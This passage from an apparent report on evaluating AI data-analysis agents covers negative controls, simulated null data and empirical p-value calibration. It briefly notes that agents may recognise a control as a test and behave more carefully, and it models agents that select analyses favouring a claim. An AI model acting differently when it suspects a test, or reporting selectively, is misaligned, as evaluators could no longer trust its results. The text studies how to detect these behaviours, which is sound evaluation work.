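An agent might also recognise a control as a test and behave more carefully than usual. Few researchers would seriously ask whether the number of frames in a heart scan correlates with weight. The VERITAS results can't show whether any agent recognised a control as a test, but Zhang and Li's experience with a telltale file name suggests that agents pick up such clues.

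Anonymising the variables makes memory much less useful. The claim becomes "group A has a lower value of variable 7 than group B", and the agent has to look at the data to test it. But anonymising also prevents the agent from applying knowledge that it ought to use, such as that an ejection fraction above 100% is impossible, or that tumour grade lies on the path between a mutation and the amount of enhancing tissue. Running both versions measures any drop in the score, but doesn't show whether the agent had been relying on remembered answers or needed the names to analyse the data properly.

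Fresh simulations have no published answer for an agent to remember, and an evaluator can make as many as the precision calculations require. However, they may be tidier than real data.

The most convincing controls closely imitate the real question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new measurement from brain scans predicts survival in the 395 grade 4 patients with survival data. The evaluator could fit a survival model that includes age and surgery but not the new measurement, then use it to simulate new survival times for the same patients. The resulting null datasets would have realistic scans, missing values and age effects. In other copies, the evaluator would plant an effect, such as a death rate 1.5 times as high in patients with a high value of the measurement. The agent would receive each copy in a separate session, with the same wording and instructions as the real question.

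Bots and colleagues advise epidemiologists to list the likely sources of bias first, check that each control shares them, and decide in advance what will count as a null result. This advice is also useful for evaluating agents, though the evaluator would add coding errors and selective reporting to the list. But matched controls only test for problems the evaluator has thought of and managed to reproduce. If sicker patients were scanned on a different machine and nobody recorded it, the simulated copies will not contain that bias.

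### Correcting new results with old errors

Empirical calibration uses real negative controls to estimate biases like this one, and then adjusts the results of new analyses accordingly. In their study of depression treatments, Schuemie and colleagues compared it to calibrating a scale with objects of known weight. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain the version for p-values. It has four steps:

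1. Collect many questions where the true effect should be zero. For a study of flu vaccines, the researchers chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe.
2. Run the same method on all of them and record each estimate and its standard error.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the systematic error, which is the part of the estimates' deviation from zero that chance doesn't explain. Call its mean μ and its standard deviation σ.
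4. For a new estimate b with standard error s, calculate the p-value against this distribution instead of against zero.

For a claim that the effect is positive, the formula is

p_calibrated = 1 − Φ((b − μ) / √(σ² + s²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For risk ratios, b is the logarithm of the ratio. If the method has no systematic error, μ and σ are both zero and the formula gives the ordinary one-sided p-value.

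Imagine an agent that tends to choose analyses that favour the claim. On 60 no-effect claims, its estimates average 0.1 standard deviations in the claimed direction, and σ is 0.2. On a new claim, it reports an effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.15. The ordinary p-value is 0.004. The calibrated one is

1 − Φ((0.4 − 0.1) / √(0.04 + 0.0225)) = 1 − Φ(1.2) = 0.12

A larger sample would not make this result statistically significant. More data reduce the standard error but leave μ and σ unchanged, so the p-value would be 0.07 even with an infinite sample and the same estimate.

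Calibration matters most in large databases, where even a small systematic error can make a result significant. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 negative controls and found only a small systematic error, with 95% of hazard ratios expected to fall between 0.88 and 1.18 when there is no true effect. But the sample was so large that ten of the 22 controls were significant at a threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the controls was significant, and neither was the association with any of the eight skin diseases under study, including one that had been a main finding. The improvement on the controls is weaker evidence for the calibration than it appears, because the correction was estimated from the same 22 controls.

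### When calibration fails

Calibration assumes that the error on the new question comes from the same distribution as the errors on the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption "a leap of faith", but argue that it is a smaller leap than assuming no systematic error. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data (2016)* points out that the method also needs the errors to follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance can be estimated correctly from the controls.

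In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested a related method that calibrates confidence intervals. They simulated 500 datasets of 50,000 people for each scenario and used five negative controls and positive controls made from those five. In one scenario, the analysis left out a variable that influenced both treatment and outcome.

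| Controls | 95% intervals that contain the true effect | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 31% | 0.10 |
| Controls affected by the missing variable | 91% | 0.50 |
| Controls not affected by it | 36% | 0.13 |

Calibrating with unsuitable controls barely helped, because the bias did not affect those controls. Suitable controls helped a great deal but made the intervals five times as wide. Calibration did harm in another scenario, where the analysis left out an interaction between two variables. It lowered the share of intervals containing the true effect from 96% to 87%, even with controls that shared the fault exactly. Increasing the number of controls from five to 30 usually made little difference, so Hwang and colleagues put more weight on choosing suitable controls than on having many.

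Faulty controls cause the opposite problem and make calibration hide real findings, as İnkaya and Güngör found with the prostate-cancer drugs they studied. If some of the supposed no-effect questions have real effects, the error distribution becomes too wide. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a model that allows for a mixture of valid and invalid controls. In simulations, it detected real effects more often than the standard method.

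### What an agent would need

The VERITAS bank could not support this kind of calibration. Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 negative controls, but the bank has only four claims intended to have no effect. Typical reversed-direction controls cannot be used either, because their true effects are neither zero nor precisely known. The agents also report effects on several scales, including standard deviations, rank differences and hazard ratios, so an evaluator would have to convert these to one scale with standard errors or calibrate each type of analysis separately.

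Each control would have to go through the agent's whole workflow under the same conditions as the real claim. The choice of controls also determines which errors the correction covers. Shuffled data contain no confounding, so they can reveal that an agent selects favourable results but not that it is misled by confounding. Real variables with no causal link between them can reveal both errors. The replay correction proposed by Gunsilius and colleagues doesn't need these controls, but it addresses only the agent's selection of analyses.

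The assumption that errors are normally distributed is doubtful for agents. A drug-safety method applies the same procedure every time, so its errors probably vary fairly smoothly, but an agent may analyse 55 of 60 claims correctly and make serious coding errors on the other five. A single normal curve would then be too wide for the sound analyses and too narrow for the faulty ones. Runs that crash give no estimate, and leaving them out could make the agent's errors look smaller than they are.

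Controls with a true effect of zero also do not reveal some errors, such as subtracting the groups in the wrong order or mixing up the patients. An evaluator who wants to correct for such errors needs planted effects of several sizes as well. The correction would still apply only to the agent's estimates, so an agent that misreads a p-value of 0.78 as support for a claim would misread the calibrated p-value too.
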